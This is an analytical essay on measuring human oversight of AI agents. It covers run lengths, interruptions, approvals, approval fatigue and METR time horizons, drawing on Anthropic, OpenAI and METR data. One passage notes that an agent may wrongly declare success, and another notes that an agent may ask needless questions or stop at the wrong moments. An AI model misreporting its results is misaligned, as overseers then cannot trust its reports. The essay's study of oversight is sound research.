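The short turns add up to 4,455 seconds and the long one lasts 2,700, so the long turn makes up about 38% of all agent time. The median would be 45 seconds no matter how long that turn lasted.

The two summaries differ because a median gives every turn equal weight, while a time-weighted share gives every second equal weight. The share is the total time in runs at least as long as a chosen threshold, divided by the total time in all runs. It measures how much of the agents' work happens in long stretches, which matters more for oversight than the length of a typical turn. In the example, someone who looked in at a random second of agent time would have a 38% chance of finding the 45-minute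 turn, even though it is only one turn in a hundred.

The example does not model Anthropic's data, where about one turn in a thousand was that long. If 999 turns lasted 45 seconds each and one lasted 45 minutes, the long turn would take up less than 6% of the total time. The true share for Claude Code could be quite different, because it depends on all the turns in between, and a median and one extreme percentile are not enough to calculate it.

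A few runs can dominate a time-weighted share. If the 45-minute turn was actually a frozen program, removing it would reduce the 38% to zero. A team should therefore check its longest runs individually before publishing the share. Extreme percentiles are also unreliable in small samples. With 300 runs, the 99.9th percentile will in practice be close to the single longest run.

A research group could reasonably summarize its run lengths with the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the share of agent time in runs longer than, say, 1, 4 and 12 hours. The thresholds should stay the same from one report to the next. The total hours in long runs are also useful, because an influx of short runs lowers the share of time in long runs even if there are as many long runs as before.

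The shares still depend on what counts as one run and on whether time means clock time or active time. In the overnight example, all 14 hours fall in runs longer than 4 hours if the whole chain counts as one run, but none do if each agent process counts separately. If a long run is mostly waiting for training, weighting by clock time makes it count for much more than weighting by active time does.

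### Runs that have not finished

Some runs will still be going when data collection ends. Leaving them out biases the results towards short runs, because long runs are more likely to cross the cut-off. This hardly matters when turns last 45 minutes and the data cover months. But if an analyst collects one week of logs from a research group whose runs start at random times, about 1% of two-hour runs would be unfinished when the week ends, compared with 62% of runs as long as the 104-hour campaign that Zhou and colleagues describe.

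Treating the cut-off as the end of the run is also wrong, because it records a run that might last four days as lasting one. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that they know only its minimum length. Medical studies have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end, and the standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, also works for agents.

In an example with five runs, three finished after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and two were still going at the cut-off, after 3 and 10 hours. For each finishing time, in order, the Kaplan-Meier method calculates what fraction of the runs known to have lasted that long continued beyond it.

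- At 1 hour, one of five runs ends, so an estimated 80% last longer.
- At 2 hours, one of the remaining four ends. Three quarters of 80% is 60%.
- By 4 hours, the run last seen at 3 hours has dropped out of the count, which leaves two. One of them ends, and half of 60% is 30%.

The estimated median is 4 hours, the first point at which the estimate falls below 50%. Dropping the unfinished runs would have given a median of 2 hours, and treating them as finished would have given 3. With only five runs, the estimate is very uncertain, but both of these methods typically underestimate the median.

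When time allows, a simpler solution is to include every run that started in a given week and publish only after all of them have finished. Otherwise, the report should say how many runs were unfinished and how long each had lasted. Hours from unfinished runs before the cut-off are agent time, so they belong in the total for time-weighted shares. But the share in long runs is provisional until those runs end, because a run that has lasted 3 hours may still pass a 4-hour threshold.

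If collection starts on Monday, a run already under way that morning should keep its true start time if the log has it. Otherwise, its measured length will be too short. But including such runs while leaving out short ones that ended on Sunday would bias the sample towards long runs, which is another reason to select runs by when they started.

When a person interrupts a run, the time the agent worked without human input is fully measured, because the interruption ends that interval. If the aim is instead to estimate how long the agent could have gone on, the run is censored, and the Kaplan–Meier method is less reliable. It assumes that interrupted runs would otherwise have lasted about as long as the rest, but people tend to interrupt an agent when something is going wrong.

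## Counting interruptions, questions and approvals

An analyst has to count human contacts to find out why each stretch of work ended and who ended it, because run lengths don't show either. The usual counts overlap. An interruption is a stop that a person causes while the agent is working. An agent-initiated stop happens when the agent asks a question or requests approval. An intervention changes or corrects the work, and it can follow either kind of stop. A researcher who halts an agent to say that it has loaded the wrong dataset is both interrupting and intervening, but one who halts it because the answer is already on the screen is only interrupting.

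### Where one contact ends and the next begins

People often send several messages in a row or take over for a while, so the analyst needs a rule for what counts as one intervention. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats an unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, so someone who clicks through five pages and then hands back control has intervened once. It measures the amount of human work separately, as the ratio of human steps to agent steps, and records whether the agent took over again afterwards. A similar rule would suit coding agents, where three messages sent before the agent resumes work would count as one intervention.

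Some contacts are hard to classify even with a clear rule. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes agents that translated six programs and raised 125 requests for help. Another agent resolved 96 of them, and the other 29 went to the human user, who spent about five minutes on each. Ten of the 29 clarified the task, six corrected an agent that had gone off track, and three were timeouts or token limits that needed only a restart. The published count excludes four other quick fixes, such as restarting a hanging agent, because they took seconds. The number of interventions could be 26 without the restarts, 29 as published, or 33 with every fix included.

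Product logs can make these distinctions even harder to draw. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code records a "user prompt" event even for turns that the program starts on its own, so counting those events would overstate the number of messages people sent. Jellyfish Research acknowledges that it can't tell from its data whether a person was interrupting a run or giving the agent more context.

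### What to divide by

A count of interruptions means little without a denominator, and the choice of denominator can reverse a trend. In this invented example, new users' turns last one minute and experienced users' turns last three.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100 | 100 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 9 |
| Total agent time | 100 minutes | 300 minutes |
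| Interruptions per agent-hour | 3 | 1.8 |

Experienced users interrupt almost twice as many of their turns but interrupt 40% less often per hour of agent work.

*Wink* (2026) shows the same problem on a smaller scale, in a live experiment with a system that automatically steers misbehaving coding agents back on course. Engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%, which the paper interprets as a sign of greater agent autonomy. But the agent's running time per session also fell, by 4.3%, although that change was not statistically significant. If both estimates are right, interventions per agent-hour barely changed. The paper's conclusion could still be correct if sessions accomplished as much as before, since people would then have given less help per task.

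The unit also affects how busy the people seem. *Codified Context* records 2,801 human prompts over 70 days, or about 40 a day, 10 per session, or 17 per 100 agent steps.

Interventions per task is probably the best measure of how much help agents need, but it requires someone to decide where tasks begin and end. OpenAI uses a simpler version, the share of tasks with at least one intervention. A rate per session is easy to calculate, but it falls if people start opening a new conversation for every small request.

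Agent-hours suit questions about oversight because they relate human contact to the amount of work that could go wrong. Rates per agent-hour need careful interpretation when agents work in parallel. A researcher who runs six agents for an hour and steps in six times intervenes six times per hour of their own time but only once per agent-hour. In machine-learning research, the rate also depends on whether the hours include waiting for training jobs. One correction during the overnight example would be one per 14 hours of elapsed time or one per 6 hours of activity.

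Measuring supervision as a share of time has a similar weakness. Jellyfish Research calls supervision low when a person is active for 30% of a turn or less. By that measure, 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length had low supervision, compared with 83% of the longest turns. Much of this gap arises because the same amount of activity is a smaller share of a longer turn. Two minutes of typing take up 40% of a five-minute turn but only 2% of a 100-minute one, so the same effort would count as low supervision only in the longer turn.

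No single denominator suits every question, so a team should publish the raw number of contacts and the number of turns, sessions, tasks and agent-hours. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

### Approvals

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a steady build-up of trust. It adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences as they learned the product.

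Nobody can repeat this measurement in the same form, because Anthropic made Auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. A new user may now run the agent without manual approvals and without having chosen to. An analyst comparing auto-approval rates before and after that date would see a jump in apparent trust caused by the new default.

Counting only full auto-approval also misses the many users who auto-approve only some commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A session with such a rule may count as manually approved even if the agent works for an hour without asking for approval.

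Approvals of different things belong in separate counts. According to the same announcement, users reject only 3% of requests for a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Approving a plan is therefore much better evidence of human direction than approving a command. If a report pools the two, the total will mostly reflect routine clicks rather than the few decisions that people seem to think about.

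People can check requests less carefully when they have to approve many of them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers may be more careful with their own code, since the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result in support of Auto mode. Still, the drop suggests that a project may be less protected with twenty approvals an hour than with two.

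### Interruptions and questions

As users gained experience, they approved actions by hand less often and interrupted more often. In Anthropic's study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification. Across 500,000 sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked questions more often than humans interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

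The study then looked at the reasons for each kind of stop, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
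| Because the request was unclear or left something out | 13% | They could manage alone from there | 7% |
| Because it lacked a password or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

These are shares within each kind of stop, so the table doesn't show which kind is more common. It does show that many of the agent's stops have little to do with uncertainty about the task. The 12% that request credentials or access are the easiest to prevent, because a person can often supply both before the run starts. This is useful for overnight runs, when a missing password could stop the agent with nobody there to provide it.

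Claude identified and grouped the reasons, and Anthropic's staff then merged some closely related groups and edited their names. Because of privacy rules, the staff could not read the underlying conversations, so they couldn't judge whether the question at an individual stop had been necessary. They checked classifications against internal data where possible.

Baumann and colleagues checked the pattern in Claude Code sessions they collected from open-source developers and found the opposite, with users interrupting more often than the agent asked for clarification. The agent asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

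Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions that the agent asks through a dedicated tool, which would miss a question typed at the end of an ordinary reply. The mix of tasks also matters, since agents in their data asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Missing sessions probably don't explain the difference. The dataset excludes sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, and these may well contain more interruptions than average, in which case including them would widen the gap with Anthropic's result.

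Some interruptions are replies to the agent. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns that Baumann and colleagues examined, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although that action makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. The user had probably read the plan and wanted something different. Logs record these turns as human interruptions, but the agent had already paused to ask for approval, so they are better counted as agent-initiated stops.

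### Whether experienced users monitor more actively

Anthropic attributes the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions to experienced users supervising differently. Instead of approving each step, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The best argument for this is that people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. Interviews also suggest that developers see watching an agent as a distinct kind of work. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers explained what oversight meant to them and, without prompting, distinguished real-time monitoring from planning with the agent beforehand.

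But the interruption rate could also rise because experienced users take on harder tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges may need more human input. This is plausible, since interruptions in its data became more common as tasks became more complex. Comparing new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty would show how much of the rise is not due to harder tasks.

Anthropic also concedes that the default settings pushed new users towards approving actions one by one. This affects the interruption rate because a user in Manual mode can object by refusing a request, while a user who auto-approves everything has to interrupt. Suppose a turn in Manual mode brings four permission requests and the user refuses each with an independent probability of 3%. About 11% of turns would then include a refusal, which is more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt. Objections could therefore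 fall with experience even as interruptions rise.

Longer turns are another possible explanation. Anthropic later reported 5 actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts. At those rates, new users who interrupt 5% of turns do so once per 100 actions, and experienced users who interrupt 9% do so 0.75 times per 100 actions. This calculation is rough, because expertise in a task is not the same as the number of sessions someone has had. Still, the per-turn rate can nearly double while people interrupt less often per action.

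The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, weekends included. They may have interrupted often from the start, and people who disliked the product would have left long before reaching that point. Following the same people from their first session would show whether they interrupt more as they gain experience.

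The reasons listed for interruptions partly support the active-monitoring explanation. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, which is what active monitoring should produce. But another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and those could become more common simply because experienced users have longer turns. A breakdown of reasons by user experience would help settle the question.

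The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that experienced users leave agents unsupervised, but not to show that they watch more closely than new users. Interruptions are also an incomplete measure of supervision, because a developer who agrees on a detailed plan and blocks dangerous commands in advance may supervise an agent well and rarely interrupt it.

### Interventions at Anthropic and human involvement in API use

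Between August and December 2025, interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks they gave it doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff were granting Claude more autonomy and getting better results.

That may be right, but the success rate applies only to the most difficult of four categories, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions. If employees also began to use Claude for more easy tasks, the average could have fallen without any drop in interventions on the hardest ones. Claude judged both the difficulty of each task and whether it had succeeded.

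The study also estimated that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on Anthropic's public API for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who tend to allow more independence, may submit a disproportionate share of complex tasks.

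Claude made these judgements too. Anthropic's staff checked a sample and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages processes human text without anyone directing it. Both percentages are therefore upper bounds, and the true gap between them may differ from the reported one. If Claude had wrongly labelled 10 percentage points of the simple calls and none of the complex ones, the true gap would be 10 points instead of 20. The percentages also weight agents by their number of calls, so an agent that makes 1,000 calls counts 1,000 times as much as one that makes a single call.

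### Time to first intervention

An average intervention rate doesn't show whether interventions happen early or late in a run. A team deciding when to check on an agent may care more about how long runs usually go before first needing a person. Many runs finish without any intervention, so they have no such time to record, but excluding them would limit the measure to runs that needed help.

One solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which can also estimate run length when some runs are unfinished. Here it estimates the time to the first intervention, and a run that finishes without one is counted only until it finishes. Suppose three of five runs had their first intervention after 1, 4 and 10 hours, and the other two finished without an intervention after 2 and 6 hours.

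| Time | What happens | Runs under way just before | Estimated share without an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Intervention | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 2 hours | Run finishes | 4 | 80% |
| 4 hours | Intervention | 3 | 2/3 of 80% = 53% |
| 6 hours | Run finishes | 2 | 53% |
| 10 hours | Intervention | 1 | 0% |

The run that finishes at 2 hours doesn't lower the estimate, because it never needed help. But it leaves three runs in the group instead of four, so the intervention at 4 hours affects one run in three. The estimate first falls below 50% at 10 hours, so that is the median time to first intervention. The plain median of all five times is 4 hours, because it counts finishing as needing help. The median of the three interventions alone is also 4 hours.

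With so few runs, the 10-hour figure depends entirely on the last one. If that run had finished without help, the estimate would have stayed at 53% and there would be no median.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes finished runs would have been as likely to need help, had they continued, as the runs that did continue. This is often false because easy tasks tend to finish early and need little help, so the runs still going after six hours are probably harder than those that finished. Applying the risk of the hard runs to the easy ones makes the median too short. But if an agent wrongly declares success after two hours, it needed help that nobody gave, and treating that run as an ordinary completion makes the median too long.

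It is also odd to ask when a finished run would have needed help, since no work is left. Statisticians call finishing a competing risk because it prevents the intervention from ever happening. A simpler summary counts the runs with each outcome. By 4 hours, 40% of the runs had needed an intervention, 20% had finished without one and 40% were still going without one. By 10 hours, 60% had needed an intervention and 40% had finished without one. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share needing one by then is 100%, because it describes imaginary runs that never finish. For a team planning its checks, the simpler percentages are probably the better main figures, with the Kaplan–Meier median secondary if included at all.

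Both approaches also depend on when people are available to intervene. If the agent in the overnight example introduces a bug at 19:00 and the researcher fixes it at 08:30, the intervention comes 14 hours after the last human input, although the agent needed help after half an hour. Questions from the agent avoid this problem because the log records when each one was asked, even if nobody was there to answer. For runs that start in the evening, a team should report the time to the agent's first question separately from the time to the first human correction.

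## Comparing run length with the length of tasks agents can complete

How soon an agent needs help depends partly on how hard its task is. METR's task horizon, the best-known measure of how difficult a task agents can handle, expresses difficulty as the hours a skilled person would need for the task. People often compare it with run length because both are in hours, but run length measures how long the agent itself ran.

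### How METR estimates a task horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR makes that prediction.

METR starts with a fixed set of tasks. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, grouped into 79 families. Each task has written instructions, such as "train this classifier", and a program that scores the result.

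METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. About four software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeeded in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task would count as two hours long. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

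Agents attempt the same tasks on their own, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR records only whether each attempt succeeded, so the time an agent took does not affect the result.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to the human time. Its original method uses logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

In this equation, p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. At 50% success the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter.

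*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 2025 time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by roughly 43%. GPT-5 should therefore have succeeded about 36% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. Because success falls gradually as tasks get longer, an agent fails at many tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some much longer ones.

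### The 2026 estimates and where they become unreliable

METR's estimates have risen quickly. The figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, which comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
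| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The GPT-5 figure is higher than the one METR first published, which gives some idea of how much these figures change when METR revises its tasks and methods.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent growth looks faster. Horizons grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or a doubling every 4.7 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Four to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate for recent models.

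The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon well, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails, but the longest tasks in the set took people only about 30 hours. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

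The 14.5-hour figure is an earlier estimate for the same model. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which probably explains most of the change to 12 hours. The correction changed the estimates for older models less, because the task set still covered their abilities well.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that METR, where she works, has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and more often had to guess their human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the horizons depend on the human times. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than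 those who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow.

Longer tasks would help, but paying people to attempt them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to do it.

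METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The full title of the report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". A research agent that works alone for days also needs judgement, so a horizon based on automatically scored tasks probably overstates how long a research project it can handle.

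### Measuring in dollars instead of hours

A pass-or-fail score suits a task like fixing a bug better than it suits research that aims to improve a number, such as training time, as far as possible. In July 2026, METR proposed another scale for such problems, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human achieves more on larger ones.

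METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then started six agents from a record of about 86 seconds and compared their progress with that rate. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

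This scale has an advantage for machine-learning research because it includes the cost of experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of spending in most of the runs. METR's task horizon doesn't fully specify how much compute an agent may use.

The scale also helps explain why a longer unattended run may achieve little more than a shorter one. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so they make quick progress and then run out of improvements to find. Even if an agent beats a human with a budget of $1,000, running it twice may therefore not double the gain. An agent left alone for a weekend could find nearly all of its improvements by Friday night.

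An expenditure horizon isn't a run length either. An agent could spend $3,000 in an afternoon on many processors or over several weeks on one. At $150 an hour, $3,000 would buy 20 hours of human work, but METR calls this kind of conversion "somewhat awkward" when experiments take a large share of the budget.

### Why a horizon is not a run length

Suppose a skilled researcher would need four hours of work to set up and analyse the comparison in the overnight example. The task length would then be four hours, although the agent ran unattended for 14 hours, mostly waiting for training jobs. The same agent might finish a four-hour programming task with no training jobs in 15 minutes. Run length can therefore be well above or well below task length, even when the agent succeeds at both tasks.

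There are other differences besides speed.

| | Task horizon | Run length |
|---|---|---|
| Whose time it counts | A skilled person's | The agent's |
| Whether the agent must succeed | Yes, at a stated rate | No |
| Human contact | None during the attempt | A question, approval or interruption may end the run |
| Cost of a mistake | A failed test | Possibly lost data or wasted computing |
| Choice of tasks | METR's fixed set | Whatever people ask for |

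A major difference between the two measures is that a run can be long even if the agent fails, as when it spends 14 hours training on the wrong data and completes nothing. A run can also be short because the agent finished a difficult job quickly and reported back.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code compared METR's task-length estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 5 hours, with the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in its own data, about 42 minutes. The study included a caveat about comparing the two figures, but suggested a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

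The contrast is weak evidence for an overhang. If an agent worked about seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a task that takes a person four hours 50 minutes in one 42-minute turn, without anyone limiting its autonomy. Also, most turns are short because most requests are small, and a user who asks for a spelling correction isn't limiting the agent's autonomy either. A better test would be whether agents succeed without help on the work people actually give them.

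### Whether run length and horizons have grown together

If better models were the main reason that people leave agents alone for longer, run lengths and horizons might grow at similar rates. At first sight they did. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from about 25 to about 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026, or roughly 3.3 months. The doubling time is

3.3 × log(2) / log(45/25) ≈ 3.9 months

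which is close to the four months or so for recent horizons.

But the match depends heavily on the end date, because the percentile fell after mid-January. If it was 42 minutes when the study came out in mid-February, the doubling time from late September would be about six months. Someone who measured from January would find no growth.

While the longest turns were getting somewhat shorter, METR's best estimate of the time horizon rose from nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about two and a half months later. At that rate, the horizon would double in under two months, although the confidence interval is wide enough to allow almost no growth.

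Even a closer match between run length and task length would not show that one caused the other, because the products and their users were changing over the same months, and better models can shorten turns as well as lengthen them. A single rise over 3.3 months, followed by a fall, isn't enough to separate these effects. To separate them, a company could compare the same users' turn lengths on tasks of similar size across several model releases.

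### The constant-hazard model

A 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work, so a team may want to know the length of task an agent can complete 90% or 99% of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a simple model might answer this. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, and that any failure ruins the whole task.

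Let h be the 50% horizon. The agent has a one-half chance of getting through the first h hours of the task. If it does, it has a one-half chance of getting through the next h hours, so it completes a task of length 2h a quarter of the time. For a task of any length t,

success = 2^(−t/h)

Statisticians call the rate of failure among attempts still going the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. Turning the formula round gives the task length for any success rate p:

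t = h × log₂(1/p)

If h = 10 hours, the agent would have an 80% chance of completing a 3.2-hour task, a 90% chance of completing a 1.5-hour task, and a 99% chance of completing a task of only about 9 minutes. Raising the required reliability from 50% to 99% divides the task length by 69.

The model is useful for showing how quickly small risks add up, but METR's results don't fit it well. If the hazard were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every AI model. For GPT-5, it was 5.5 times as long. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of almost 14, though these estimates are much less reliable.

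The table compares the two curves for an imaginary agent with a 10-hour horizon. The right-hand column uses METR's logistic formula with the slope implied by the GPT-5 figures.

| Success rate | Task length with a constant hazard | Task length with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 40 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
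| 25% | 20 hours | 39 hours |

With GPT-5's slope, the agent succeeds less often on short tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, and more often on very long ones. The 99% row is the least trustworthy in both columns because it is so far from the 50% point.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis gives another reason to doubt a constant hazard. They estimated from the data how task difficulty rises with the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, GPT-4, with its 4-minute horizon, should complete 71% of 2-minute tasks but fewer than 1% of 30-minute tasks. That gap is implausible if the tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. They also conclude that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

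A mixture of tasks with different hazards could explain part of the misfit. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar and it never fails at them, while on the other half it has a constant hazard and a 2-hour horizon. It then completes 75% of 2-hour tasks and 62.5% of 4-hour tasks. A constant hazard across all tasks that gave the same 75% at 2 hours would give only 56% at 4 hours. The overall hazard therefore seems to fall with task length, although it is constant within each group.

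Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, a possibility the model excludes. An agent that loads the wrong dataset may see strange results an hour later and start again, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't ruin the task.

The model also does not predict how many hours an agent can run before failing, because t is human working time. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would spend 38 minutes on a 3.2-hour task. Anyone who uses these success rates to decide when to check on an agent first has to convert human working time to agent running time.

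### Success and intervention in OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's figures link task length to human involvement most directly, because both were measured on the same real tasks. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge sessions and grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its success chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several length groups.

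According to the report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of the tasks of that length without human input, even if every task succeeded. For example, if they succeeded at 70% of the tasks and 55% of those successes involved an intervention, they completed only 31.5% of the tasks without one.

In November, OpenAI reported that unassisted success on two-to-four-hour tasks had risen from 23% in March to 46%. If success falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's results imply, the horizon (the length of task that agents complete alone half the time) would have grown about 3.6-fold, doubling roughly every four months. It would be around two to four hours, well below METR's 12-hour estimate for a model released in February.

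But changes in what researchers ask for could account for some of the rise. OpenAI's figures, as Udinmwen reports them, include a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding, meaning work on the software that runs trained models. Agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks. Suppose checks rose from 20% of tasks in March to 50% later, the rest were all inference coding, and neither success rate changed. Overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. These shares are invented, but OpenAI did find that researchers' use of agents to monitor runs rose notably between January and August.

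Task choice can also hide progress, because people may give agents harder work as they improve, and the extra failures hold the success rate down. In *How agents are transforming work*, OpenAI found that individual users of Codex moved towards longer tasks between December 2025 and May 2026. By the end of that period, 80.6% had made a request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 70.2% had made one that would take over an hour. The share who had asked for more than eight hours' work grew fastest, from a low base. Each share includes anyone who made at least one such request, so the shares could rise simply because people used Codex more.

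Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, partly solves this problem, but the kind of work within each group can still change. A company could calculate the success rate for each kind of work every month and always weight the rates by March's mix of work. It could also rerun a fixed sample of March's tasks with each new model, though without the researchers who were available to answer questions the first time.

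The length groups are based on a classifier's estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. If the classifier tends to label one-hour jobs as two-hour jobs, agents will seem able to handle longer tasks than they can. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also favours agents, because open-ended research is harder to score than a bug fix.

### How far real work falls short of the benchmark

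Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the new company data to argue that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real research. He compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models, which he converts into METR's units from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks. The converted estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, his conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and so implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

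The factor of 33 is probably too large to be explained by the method alone, but it is only a rough estimate of the gap. METR did not directly measure the benchmark figure used in the comparison. The comparison also assumes that the conversion holds for horizons at the edge of METR's task set, where METR's own estimates are least reliable.

The 80% standard is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfil, an objection that Naam considers. Requests at work are sometimes impossible or depend on information the agent can't get. If 15% of requests were like that, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is therefore compatible with a 50% horizon of a few hours, which is roughly what OpenAI's November figure suggests.

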